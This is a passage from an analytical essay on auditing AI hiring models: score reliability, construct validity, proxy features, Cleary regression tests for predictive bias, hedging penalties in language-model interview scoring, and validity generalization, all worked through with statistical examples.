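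Selecting features for prediction also works against internal consistency. A feature improves a fitted model most when it adds information the others lack, so fitting tends to favor features that hardly correlate with one another. A low alpha is therefore not a sign of a fault. A high alpha isn't reassuring either, because alpha rises with the number of features. Two hundred almost unrelated traces, with an average correlation of 0.02, have an alpha of 0.80, about the same as the ten-item questionnaire.

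An auditor can still compare whole scores. If the interview has twelve questions, the model can score the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones separately, and the two scores should agree. This checks consistency even when the components of the score differ from one another. It doesn't show what the model is measuring, so the auditor still needs the comparison with other measures.

### What models pick up in interviews

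Research on automated video interviews began with personality. In 2022, Louis Hickman and colleagues studied whether personality scores from these interviews were reliable, valid and generalizable. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* presents the results as a sign that automated interviews could be an alternative to self-reports.

In a follow-up, *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) applied algorithms trained on speech from people with little at stake to a harder case, real high-stakes interviews. The automated scores resembled interviewers' ratings more than they resembled self-reports or referees' reports. All four measures, including the human ones, showed weak discriminant evidence, so the algorithms alone don't explain the problem. An auditor who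 finds a high correlation between a model's scores for different qualities should check whether human interviewers separate those qualities any better.

They also found that every personality score except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words the candidate spoke. The researchers had designed the algorithms to work from the meaning of the words. A strong link to word count suggests an explanation for scores that run together, and a partial correlation can test it:

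r(xy without z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Suppose the billing line's two model scores, which correlate 0.75, each correlate 0.80 with word count. After controlling for word count, their correlation is (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. Most of the overlap would then come from how much people talk. This calculation can remove too much, because candidates with more relevant experience may also have more to say. A cleaner test would add empty sentences to the same answer and check whether the score rises.

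Newer systems, which score competencies such as leadership, seem to have a similar problem. Liff and colleagues report an average convergent correlation of 0.66 for their automated scores, compared with 0.58 for different competencies. The convergent correlation is higher, as it should be, but only slightly. The scores were fairly stable when people repeated the interview, with a correlation of 0.72, so random error is not the main reason the competencies overlap.

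*The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* reports a study of 117 people who wrote answers to twelve interview questions. A language model scored four competencies (collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking) on an eleven-point scale, and the scores correlated substantially with one another. The researchers also included a neutral question, which is a simple and clever check. If a model gives an answer to a neutral question as high a leadership score as an answer about leading a team, it is probably scoring how well the person writes.

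A model's scores may also agree with people's even when the model misses the errors they found. In *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) gave 3,890 transcripts of mock interviews to three human-resources managers and several older language models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The managers and models scored six aspects of communication, such as fluency, relevance and grammar, and listed the errors in each answer. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were close to the managers', but it often missed the errors. If a model gives an answer the same low grammar score as a manager but can't identify the mistakes, it may have reached that score in some other way.

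Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, which averaged about 70 words. If the software removed hesitations, it removed part of the evidence for fluency, and the managers and the models could agree about fluency even though both missed that evidence.

Speech recognition might introduce another irrelevant influence, because it makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether those mistakes affected automated interview scores in samples of 1,014 and 414 people, and found no meaningful bias in the scores. Errors early in the process don't always change the result, so an auditor should measure their effect on the scores before assuming harm.

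### Does the same answer get the same score?

In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), Zhu, Sheng and colleagues tested how reliably nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate interview answers. They took ten questions about past behaviour, such as "Tell me about a time you failed", and one answer to each, from a popular online collection of exemplary answers. The prompt asked each model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and choose one of five ratings, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". They set the models to their least random setting, repeated each request 10 to 50 times and collected 4,600 ratings in all.

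They summarised consistency with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In simplified form it is

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeats)

An ICC of 1 means repeating the request never changes a rating, and an ICC near 0 means the ratings differ as much between repeats as between answers. The table shows five of the nine models. The second column gives the share of answers that received the same rating on every repeat, from the worst run to the best. The third gives the standard deviation of a model's average ratings across the ten questions.

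| Model | Same rating every time | Spread across questions | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 pro | 80% | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80–100% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60–80% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10–50% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Gemini 3 Flash changed its ratings of most answers, yet its ICC is much higher than that of GPT-5.4 mini, which usually gave the same rating again. GPT-5.4 mini rated nearly every answer the same, so its few changes are large compared with the differences between answers. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings differed more from answer to answer, so its changes, with a standard deviation of up to 0.37, matter less. With a standard deviation of 0.68 between answers, 0.68² / (0.68² + 0.37²) is 0.77, close to the ICC in the table. An employer needs to know both the ICC and how often ratings repeat, because a model can be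 perfectly repeatable by rating everyone the same.

Two of the audit's main results are weaker than they look. Zhu and colleagues write that the models use only about two points of a five-point scale, since 77 percent of the ratings were "Leaning Hire", 14 percent were "Leaning No Hire" and none were "No Hire". But every answer came from a collection of exemplary answers, and human interviewers might also rate ten respectable answers alike. Testing whether the models use the whole scale would require some bad answers. The lack of variety in answer quality also lowers the ICC, much as range restriction lowers a validity coefficient.

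They also report that models from the same company can disagree more than models from different companies, but this rests on a single pair. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.4 pro's rankings of the ten answers correlated at 0.31 for senior jobs and 0.25 for mid-level ones, while two Gemini models correlated at 0.94 and two Claude models at 0.89. With ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 has a confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8.

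The audit also claims that the same answer can get ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question. The design can't show this, because each question had its own answer, so a low rating could be due to the question or the answer.

The finding that switching models changes results still holds. GPT-5.4 pro rated the answers about a conflict and about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, and GPT-5.4 mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. Both models were perfectly consistent on these answers, but at least one is wrong, and there were no human ratings to show which. A vendor update is enough to make a reliability study out of date, and newer models have appeared since the audit in March 2026, which is a reason to rerun it on whatever model an employer uses.

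Agreement between models can be much higher on other material. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), scores from GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models, each averaged over three runs, correlated at about 0.90 or higher. Averaging removes some random error, and the answers may have varied more in quality than ten model answers do, both of which would raise the correlations. Yet GPT's average score was 0.175 points above Qianwen's on a 0-to-4 scale. Models that rank people in nearly the same order can still disagree about who passes a fixed cutoff.

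Prompting also matters. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) had a language model score short structured interviews that test qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. The model first cleaned up the transcript, then scored each quality separately, using three scored examples. Its agreement with human scores averaged 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 for models they had trained specially for the task. That made it about as reliable as human experts. Scoring each quality separately might also stop one good impression from raising every score, and a multitrait-multimethod table could test this.

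### When an answer contains too little to judge

If a candidate describes refunding a customer but doesn't mention checking the account first, her answer doesn't show whether she checked it. A model that must return a score will probably return one anyway. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) examines when a language model should decline to decide. Alsayed cites Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026), who investigated how the choice of model, prompt and evaluation design affect interview scores, and argues that consistency with human ratings doesn't establish that a particular answer justifies a particular recommendation.

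Alsayed used 540 invented answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each scenario, GPT-5.4-mini wrote answers that showed competence, answers that showed bad practice, and answers that left out what a judge would need to know. It wrote each one in three styles. He then compared four procedures, each of which could advance a candidate, reject one or defer:

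- The first gave each rubric item a score from 1 to 4 and deferred when the average fell in the middle.
- The second sorted the evidence for each item into positive, negative or insufficient.
- The third also checked that the model's supporting quotations appeared in the answer.
- The fourth added a stability check, which deferred all three styles of an answer unless they led to the same decision.

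For two sets of 216 answers, the table shows how many answers each procedure decided and how often those decisions disagreed with the reference decisions.

| Procedure | Decided, first set | Disagreed, first set | Decided, second set | Disagreed, second set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only | 67% | 6.2% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Sorted evidence | 92% | 13.1% | 93% | 4.5% |
| With quotation check | 89% | 13.5% | 90% | 4.1% |
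| With stability check | 77% | 9.0% | 85% | 3.8% |

Using scores alone produced the fewest disagreements but deferred about three in ten answers. In the second set, the sorted-evidence procedure advanced six answers that it should not have by the reference standard, all of which GPT-5.4-mini had written to contain too little information. The model treated missing information as evidence of competence even though it could have chosen "insufficient".

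Checking quotations barely helped, since only six of the 648 judgments in the second set failed the check. The model rarely made up a quotation, but a real quotation can be irrelevant, and a recruiter who sees one next to each score may trust the score too much.

Across both sets, the stability check withheld 37 decisions, of which 12, about a third, had disagreed with the reference. Among all 387 decisions before the check, 34, or 9 percent, had disagreed. So an answer is worth reviewing if rewording it changes the decision. But the check also withheld many decisions that had agreed with the reference. In the second set, these made up ten of the eleven withheld decisions, and all ten came from groups in which two versions advanced and the third was deferred.

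The stability check also depends on rewordings that keep the content the same, which are hard to produce. In the second set, 25 of the 72 groups were annotated as not equivalent, although GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to preserve the content. And if the job calls for clear communication, a clumsier version *should* score lower. An auditor can avoid this difficulty by changing something clearly irrelevant, such as the file format of a résumé.

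All these figures measure agreement between machines. The same family of models wrote the answers and most of the reference judgments, and the study included no independent human experts or job applicants. Alsayed acknowledges these limits. The study supports offering a "defer" option and separating missing evidence from bad evidence, but it can't show which procedure picks better employees.

### Does a predictive model need a named quality?

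Some of this trouble would disappear if employers stopped claiming that scores measure particular qualities. A phone company could ask a model for the probability that an applicant will still work there in a year and test that forecast, without mentioning conscientiousness. The argument is that the company wants people who stay, so a good forecast is useful whatever it is based on.

Empirically keyed biodata is the best evidence for this view. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (Hough and Oswald, 2023), a commentary on a large reanalysis of hiring research, cites the reanalysis's average validities of 0.38 for biodata keys built from correlations and 0.22 for keys built from theory. The keys built from correlations predict much better, even though they don't explain why the items predict.

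Hough and Oswald think the comparison is unfair to theoretical keys. Researchers build an empirical key from the outcome it will later predict, but they often test a theoretical key against an overall performance rating that it was never meant to predict. In the meta-analysis behind those figures, the two kinds of key predicted about equally well when the performance rating matched what the theory was about. This is a good reply, but it shows only that theoretical keys can be about as accurate as empirical ones, so the case for naming what a score measures has to rest on something besides accuracy.

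Hough and Oswald argue that how well a test predicts performance depends on congruence, the match between what the test measures and what the criterion measures. They cite research on medical schools in which tests of interpersonal judgment predicted performance where the teaching centred on patient care, but not where it centred on basic science. Someone who knew what the tests measured could have guessed this in advance, while someone who had only a correlation from a school centred on patient care would have found out after admitting the wrong students to one centred on basic science.

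However, Hough and Oswald also report a 2022 meta-analysis in which matching narrow mental abilities to job tasks made no substantial difference to validity. Its researchers suggest that the performance measures were too broad to match such narrow abilities. That may be true, but they explained the result after seeing it, and a theory that can explain the results whether or not matching helps is less reliable for predicting where a score will work next.

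The stronger argument for considering constructs is that the criterion itself can be contaminated. Hough and Oswald note that likability can affect both interview scores and performance ratings, and they warn that AI hiring tools risk "black-box empiricism", in which nobody can see whether this has happened. Defenders of pure prediction can rightly answer that the fault lies in the ratings and that a better criterion would in principle fix it, but an employer has to suspect that likability is affecting the ratings before it will look for one.

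A call centre that hires thousands of people a year and learns within months who has left can reasonably keep checking its model instead of trying to foresee when it will fail. A firm that hires ten managers a year would need decades of results to notice that a correlation of 0.20 had disappeared, so it can't rely on checking. Knowing what a score measures matters more as outcomes become scarcer or the job and the applicants change.

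The SIOP Principles tie validity to a particular interpretation of a score, so they don't seem to require a psychological label for every model. An employer that uses a score to predict who will stay needs evidence that the score predicts retention. If the vendor's report labels that score "conscientiousness," the employer also needs evidence that it measures conscientiousness.

An employer with an unnamed score can also try to find out afterwards what it measures. The phone company could give the 200 agents in its validation study a vocabulary test and a conscientiousness questionnaire, and count the words in each agent's interview. If the score turned out to correlate with word count, the company would know to recheck it as soon as applicants began using AI to write longer answers.

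## How can a proxy be told from a real qualification?

Even if a score predicts well, an employer needs to know what its features stand for. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, describes Evolv, whose software estimated which employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors, but dropped it because racial segregation in housing can make distance an indicator of race. Yet a long commute is also a plausible reason to quit, whatever an employee's race.

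A proxy feature predicts the training outcome because it stands in for something else, and not because it is a qualification. It can stand in for different things:

- **Group membership.** If recruiters consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on their decisions will learn to mark down those colleges, and so to mark down women.
- **A biased label.** The feature goes with something that raised the label without improving the work, like the talkativeness that supervisors rewarded in an earlier example. This need not involve race or sex at all.
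- **A real skill, measured badly.** Barocas and Selbst give the example of a university's reputation, which may say little about job skills but costs the employer nothing to look up. Able people from groups that rarely attend famous universities lose out the most.

If a proxy stands in for a skill, an employer can measure that skill more directly. But if the label is biased, dropping one feature achieves little, because the next model will pick up the same bias through other features.

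### A correlation that vanishes within groups

Suppose the phone company's model gives points to applicants who captained a sports team at school. Among 200 past agents, half of them men, captaincy correlates 0.20 with supervisors' ratings and 0.50 with being a man. Being a man correlates 0.40 with the ratings. The partial correlation between captaincy and ratings, with sex held constant, is

(0.20 − 0.50 × 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.40²)] = 0

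On average, male captains received no better ratings than other men, and female captains received no better ratings than other women. The whole correlation of 0.20 arises because men were more likely to be captains and also received higher ratings, so captaincy is a proxy for sex in these data.

The calculation can't show why men received higher ratings. Supervisors may have underrated women who did equally good work, or the men may have settled more calls, perhaps because the company gave them better training or easier shifts. Either explanation would produce the same three correlations. To distinguish them, the auditor needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as scores from assessors who read written records of the calls without knowing the agent's sex.

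With 200 agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the zero correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.14, so a weak relationship can't be ruled out. The overall correlation could also be zero because captaincy goes with better ratings among men and worse ratings among women.

A partial correlation above zero wouldn't prove that captaincy is a qualification either. If captaincy had correlated 0.40 with the ratings, the partial correlation would be 0.25, but that could be because captains work better in teams or because supervisors enjoy talking about sport with agents of either sex.

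Some legal scholars doubt that group membership can be separated from its proxies in this way. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that race and features such as residence and language help constitute each other, so race is not a separate fact behind them. On that view, "holding race constant" while comparing neighbourhoods removes part of what race is. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it makes a zero partial correlation harder to interpret for race than the captaincy example suggests.

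### Why deleting the group column fails

In this example, the obvious fix of removing sex from the data before fitting the model creates the problem. A regression of ratings on captaincy and sex gives captaincy a weight of 0 and sex a weight of 0.40 (in standard-deviation units). Without the sex column, the same regression gives captaincy a weight of 0.20.

Removing captaincy as well helps only if nothing else in the data reveals sex. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for data in which other features carry the same information as a protected attribute. Each feature may carry only a little. Suppose ten features each correlate 0.30 with sex and 0.10 with one another. Their sum correlates with sex at

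√[10 × 0.30² / (1 + 9 × 0.10)] ≈ 0.69

If the features are roughly normally distributed, guessing an applicant's sex from any one of them would be correct about 62 percent of the time, and guessing from all ten together about 83 percent. A reviewer who checked the features one at a time might reasonably approve all of them.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model denied the most intuitive proxies uses less intuitive ones. This happens because, as long as group membership predicts the label and the model has no direct measure of what explains the difference, any feature that carries information about the group will reduce the model's error.

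An auditor can measure redundant encoding by training a second model to predict sex from the hiring model's features. High accuracy shows that the hiring model *could* reconstruct sex, not that it does. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) similarly notes that an experiment can measure a difference in outcomes between groups without establishing its cause, and therefore defines proxy discrimination by whether the system uses a proxy. The auditor should also test how well the hiring model's final *score* predicts sex among applicants with similar qualifications.

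Another approach is to include sex when fitting the model, then score everyone as if they were the same sex. The regression with both features gives captaincy a weight of 0. This approach requires data on sex, and it works only if the bias in the ratings is a fixed deduction for belonging to a group. If supervisors also mark down blunt women but not blunt men, adding sex as a single feature won't be enough.

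### Why a valid score can still be a proxy

Captaincy correlates 0.20 with the ratings, which is statistically significant with 200 agents and would usually satisfy the Uniform Guidelines. A validation report could truthfully call captaincy a useful predictor, although it does not predict which men or which women will be rated higher.

An accurate criterion can still be a proxy. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) distinguishes models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". A faulty model is easier to challenge, because better data would expose its mistakes. A model that is too good has correctly found that some outcome the employer cares about is unevenly distributed. If buses are scarce in the neighbourhoods where most Black applicants live, Black agents may in fact quit more often, and a model that uses commuting distance will predict this accurately.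 Barocas and Selbst describe such discoveries as useful regularities that are really patterns of existing exclusion and inequality.

Finding a better correlation can't settle what to do about a model of that kind. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious threshold for how strongly a relevant feature can correlate with group membership before it becomes worrying, or for how relevant it must be to excuse a high correlation. An auditor can still supply facts that narrow the choice, starting with whether the feature adds anything the employer couldn't get another way.

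### Does the feature improve the forecast?

An auditor can measure a feature's incremental validity by adding it to a model that already contains the others. Suppose scores on the simulated billing call correlate 0.30 with supervisors' ratings and are unrelated to captaincy and sex. Adding captaincy, which correlates 0.20 with the ratings, raises the multiple correlation from 0.30 to √(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.36. But captaincy adds nothing if sex is already in the model. An auditor looking for proxies should therefore run the test both with and without group membership.

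Faults in the label also carry over into the test. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) compares a model's errors with and without an extra feature when the model learns from one outcome but the user cares about another. Their algebra implies that, for a model that predicts its label as well as its features allow, the extra feature reduces error on the outcome the user cares about only if that outcome rises, on average, by more than half as much as the feature raises the prediction.

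Suppose captaincy raises an applicant's predicted rating by 4 points. If captains' true performance is at least 2 points better than that of otherwise similar applicants, including captaincy does not worsen the forecast of performance. If it is only 1 point better, including captaincy does worsen that forecast, even though captains are slightly better and the forecast of *ratings* has improved. So when the label is biased, adding an informative feature can make the forecast of performance less accurate.

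The phone company can't observe true performance, but it can check individual features, as well as whole models, against the share of calls settled the first time. A feature that improves the forecast of supervisors' ratings but not the forecast of that share is probably picking up something about the supervisors.

### Asking for the link to the job

People who know the job can often suggest what a feature might stand for, and the company can test their suggestion. No task on the billing line depends on where an agent lives, but an experienced agent might point out that the last bus leaves before the late shift ends. The company can then ask applicants whether they can get home from a late shift, and check whether distance still improves the forecast of who stays once their answers are included. If it doesn't, the question can replace distance. The company might also find that it could keep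 more agents by ending the shift earlier.

This fits the responses that Prince and Schwarcz consider potentially effective. These responses would require more data to limit some types of proxy discrimination, or prohibit decisions based on any factor not approved in advance. Prince and Schwarcz consider banning obvious proxies ineffective.

Expert review is weak because people can easily think of a reason for almost anything. They can say that team captains must be good at teamwork, or that someone who never captained a team must be independent. An auditor should therefore turn the proposed link into a prediction that could fail. If captaincy reflects teamwork, colleagues should rate captains higher than non-captains for helping others, among both men and women. If they don't, the explanation has gained no support.

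### Does a score mean the same thing for both groups?

Differential prediction is a difference between groups in how scores relate to the criterion. The standard test, which Cleary introduced in 1968, is a regression of the criterion on the score, the group and their product:

criterion = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

If men are coded 0 and women 1, the line for men has intercept b₀ and slope b₁, and the line for women has intercept b₀ + b₂ and slope b₁ + b₃. Two invented results show how psychologists interpret these differences. In both, the criterion is the percentage of calls an agent resolves on the first try.

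| | Score of 40 | Score of 60 | Score of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men: 40 + 0.50 × score | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Women, different intercept: 36 + 0.50 × score | 56% | 66% | 76% |
| Women, different slope and intercept: 55 + 0.25 × score | 65% | 70% | 75% |

When only the intercepts differ, women settle a share of calls 4 percentage points lower than men with the same score. A single line for everybody would fall between the two groups' lines and predict too high a share for women at every score. Psychologists call this overprediction and usually read it as favouring women. When the slopes differ, the score separates good agents from poor ones less sharply among women. A single line would then predict too low a share for low-scoring women and too high a share for high-scoring women.

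An analyst tests for a slope difference by comparing the regression's fit with and without the product term. To test for an intercept difference, the analyst leaves out the product term and compares the fit with and without the group term.

Decades of such studies led psychologists to conclude that slopes rarely differ by race, and that when intercepts differ, a shared regression line usually overpredicts the performance of minority groups. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, challenged both conclusions with a simulation of nearly 16 billion samples.

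Aguinis and colleagues argued that the studies were too small to find slope differences. In one of the largest, with 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, the validity coefficients were 0.15 and 0.10. They calculated that the study had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. An 80 percent chance would have required about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, along with much more reliable performance ratings. Few employers auditing a model will have samples near that size, so a report of "no significant slope difference" is usually weak evidence that none exists.

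They also argued that because tests are imperfect, intercept differences can appear even when the groups' true regression lines are identical. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.80 within each group, and the groups average 60 and 40. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 50. The first applicant's score is probably too low and the second's too high, since their expected true scores are 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 and 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48. The applicant from the lower-scoring group will then perform slightly worse on average, and the regression will overpredict that group's performance. Aguinis and colleagues found that, under typical conditions, a statistical test meant to give false positives 5 percent of the time gave them 12 percent of the time with 250 people and 46 percent with 1,500.

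The employer sees only the observed scores, and a forecast based on them will be slightly too high for the lower-scoring group. The alarm is therefore false only as evidence that the test works differently for that group's true ability.

The replies have not settled the argument. Mattern and Patterson answered the simulation with real admissions data in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (2013), and again found that tests overpredicted Black students' grades. For jobs, Berry and Zhao concluded in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (2015) that cognitive ability tests still overpredict African Americans' performance. Berry and colleagues reported in 2020 that such tests often underpredict the performance of Hispanic applicants. Using different data and corrections, Sackett, Zhang and Berry found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations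 for Hispanic applicants instead, in *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021). The results differed partly because of corrections for range restriction.

Aguinis and Culpepper (2024) reanalysed the admissions data in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. A model with both slope and intercept differences fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latino and white students. The uniformity across the Black–white comparisons is surprising because the samples averaged only about 120 Black students each, and slopes estimated from so few people vary a lot by chance. These results concern college grades, and nobody should assume they carry over to jobs.

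### When the criterion is biased too

All these studies treat the criterion as the truth about performance. If supervisors mark women down, the regression gives misleading answers.

Suppose the simulated call is a fair test, so men and women with the same score do equally good work, but supervisors rate the women 5 points lower out of 100. The regression will return b₂ = −5 because the ratings are biased, but the usual reading is that the test overpredicts women's performance and so favours them. In Aguinis and Culpepper's equations, a group's intercept is its average criterion (here, its average rating) minus the slope times its average test score, so anything that lowers a group's ratings lowers its intercept, whether or not it affects the work.

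Suppose the company replaces the simulated call with a model fitted to those ratings. If captaincy, hobbies and other features together reveal sex, the model will learn to score women lower. The more completely it reproduces the supervisors' 5-point deduction, the closer b₂ gets to zero. When the criterion is biased, then, a model does better on the Cleary regression by copying the bias, and one that used sex directly and deducted the full 5 points would pass perfectly.

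Psychologists, as well as critics of AI, have objected to Cleary's method. *June '10 IOP Part II* (2010), a blog summary of a 2010 debate among psychologists, reports Meade and Tonidandel's argument that it "fails to tell us what we really want to know". The practical answer for an auditor is to run the regression against at least one criterion that the supervisors didn't produce. If the model shows no differential prediction for supervisors' ratings but underpredicts the share of calls women settle, it has probably learned the supervisors' bias.

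### Changing one cue at a time

In counterfactual substitution, the auditor changes one cue in an application, leaves everything else alone, and compares the scores. The method doesn't use the criterion, so biased ratings can't distort the result. But it shows only that the model responds to the cue, so the auditor still has to decide whether the response is justified.

Names are the most common cue. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan reported that language models used to match résumés to jobs tended to favour names associated with white people and with men. In later work, names made little difference on average, both in the résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues and in the main Malt experiment. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that, on Malt, women's and Arabic names received slightly lower ratings when the contract was for remote work. These studies used different prompts, jobs and models,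 so they don't show a simple trend.

A model that ignores names may still respond to colleges, hobbies and ways of speaking, which can also indicate group membership. A name, like the group column in a dataset, is the easiest cue to find and remove. A test that changes only names leaves these other cues in place.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models score confident and hedged answers to the same interview questions. The study used 100 questions, mostly suited to software engineering, with two answers to each. The confident answer stated things directly, and the hedged one used phrases such as "I think" or "it seems". Seven open-weight models scored the answers from 1 to 5. For each style, each model scored 20 simulated interviews of ten randomly chosen questions.

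| Model | Hedged answers | Confident answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B version) | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |

(The paper prints 3.89 for Phi-4's confident answers, but its overall average and its later results both imply 3.39.)

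Hedged answers scored about 20 percent lower than confident ones, averaging 2.61 against 3.28. The paper's headline figure is 25.6 percent because it divides the gap by the hedged score. Style also affected what the models wrote about candidates' knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B described the candidate as having at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews, but in only 2 of 11 hedged ones.

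The two versions were not always equivalent, though. When asked how they balance several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and impact, while the confident candidate describes using task management tools, setting priorities and allocating time. A human interviewer might also give the second answer a higher mark for its extra detail. Clarity was also part of the scoring prompt, and hedges can make an answer less clear. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to differences in content or clarity, but the experiment can't show how much.

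### Is hedging a proxy for sex?

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender, citing a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. If 22 hedges per 1,000 words lowered a candidate's score by the full 0.67 points, and the reduction were proportional to the number of hedges, this gender difference would account for only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

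The gap between women and men could be larger if the models respond mainly to hedging verbs such as "I think". Women used these 10.95 times per 1,000 words, against 6.96 for men, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.24 points. Either way, the 0.67-point gap is between somebody who hedges a lot and somebody who doesn't hedge, not between women and men.

A penalty for hedging could be a fault in the model even if it had nothing to do with sex. On the billing line, an agent who says "I think that charge is from March" when the date is uncertain may be more useful than one who confidently states the wrong month. The company could count the hedges in its agents' interviews, then check, separately for men and women, whether the agents who hedge more settle fewer calls. If they don't settle fewer, the model is penalizing a style that doesn't matter in the job.

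The accent results are harder to interpret. The researchers removed articles such as "the" and "a" from the answers, which some people omit if their first language has no articles. The change made a statistically significant difference to the scores from four of the seven models, but the paper doesn't report the size of the differences, so they could be trivial or serious.

Removing the penalty for hedging was also difficult. Telling the models not to penalise hedging reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60, and adding examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.52. Further training (fine-tuning) on pairs of hedged and confident answers reduced it to 0.23. But the 0.23 average leaves out two models the team lacked the resources to train, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest gap. The five models it did train started with an average gap of 0.55, so the reduction was about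 59 percent, not the 66 percent reported in the paper.

The training rewarded models for giving both versions the same score. A model could do that by learning to ignore hedging, or by giving nearly every answer the same score. An employer that adjusts a model this way should check afterwards that it still separates good answers from bad ones, and that its scores still predict performance.

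## Does validity shown in one setting hold in another?

It will be years before the phone company's new billing line has enough outcome records to validate a model, so a vendor will probably offer evidence borrowed from elsewhere, such as a correlation of 0.30 among an insurance company's agents. Psychologists considered such evidence nearly worthless for about fifty years before they changed their minds. Since 2022 they have been arguing over how large the borrowed figures should be.

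### How sampling error passed for differences between workplaces

According to DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), researchers from about 1925 into the 1970s believed that a test's ability to predict performance depends on the particular workplace. This belief was called situational specificity. Researchers had given the same kind of test to people in similar jobs and found very different correlations between scores and performance. Job analysis couldn't explain the differences, so they blamed unidentified features of each workplace. Under this belief, an employer needed a new validation study every time it used a test in a new place.

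In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed a duller explanation: most of the studies were small, and small studies give erratic results. If the true validity is the same everywhere, the variance that sampling error alone produces in the observed coefficients is

variance = (1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

The variance that sampling error produces is (1 − *r*²)² / (*N* − 1), where *r* is the average coefficient and *N* is the number of people in each study. With an average of 0.20 and 70 people per study, the variance is 0.96² / 69, or 0.0134, so the standard deviation is about 0.116. About 95 percent of studies would then report a coefficient between −0.03 and 0.43, even though the test works equally well at every site. An employer with a result near the bottom of that range would conclude that the test is useless, while one near the top would conclude that it is among the best ever published.

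Significance testing made the confusion worse. In a study of 70 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.235 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true validity is 0.20 everywhere, only about 38 percent of such studies will reach significance, and a reviewer who counts significant results will report that the test works in roughly four workplaces out of ten.

Schmidt and Hunter subtract the variance that sampling error would produce from the variance observed in validity coefficients across studies. Suppose 40 studies of 70 people each have an average coefficient of 0.20 and a variance of 0.0190. Sampling error accounts for 0.0134 of that variance, or about 70 percent, leaving 0.0056. Some of the remainder will come from other flaws in the studies, such as performance ratings that are less reliable at one site than at another. Only what is left after that could reflect real differences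 between workplaces.

Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, later tested, among other things, using the average *r* in the sampling-variance formula instead of each study's own. If a study reached 0.43 by luck, its own coefficient would give a sampling variance of 0.0096. That is too small, so some of the luck would count as a real difference.

The inference that validity found in some settings holds in others is called validity generalization. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award* citation for Schmidt, findings of validity generalization led the field to reject the belief that validity is specific to each situation. The citation is written to honor Schmidt and may overstate this effect, but the original evidence for that belief doesn't support it, because a uniformly valid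 test would also produce scattered results in small studies.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to judge a model too quickly. An employer that checks a hiring model on 70 agents learns little from the result, whether the correlation is 0.02 or 0.40.

### The average and the spread

Validity may still differ between workplaces even if the old evidence for such differences is ruled out. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, therefore report both the average true validity and how much it seems to vary.

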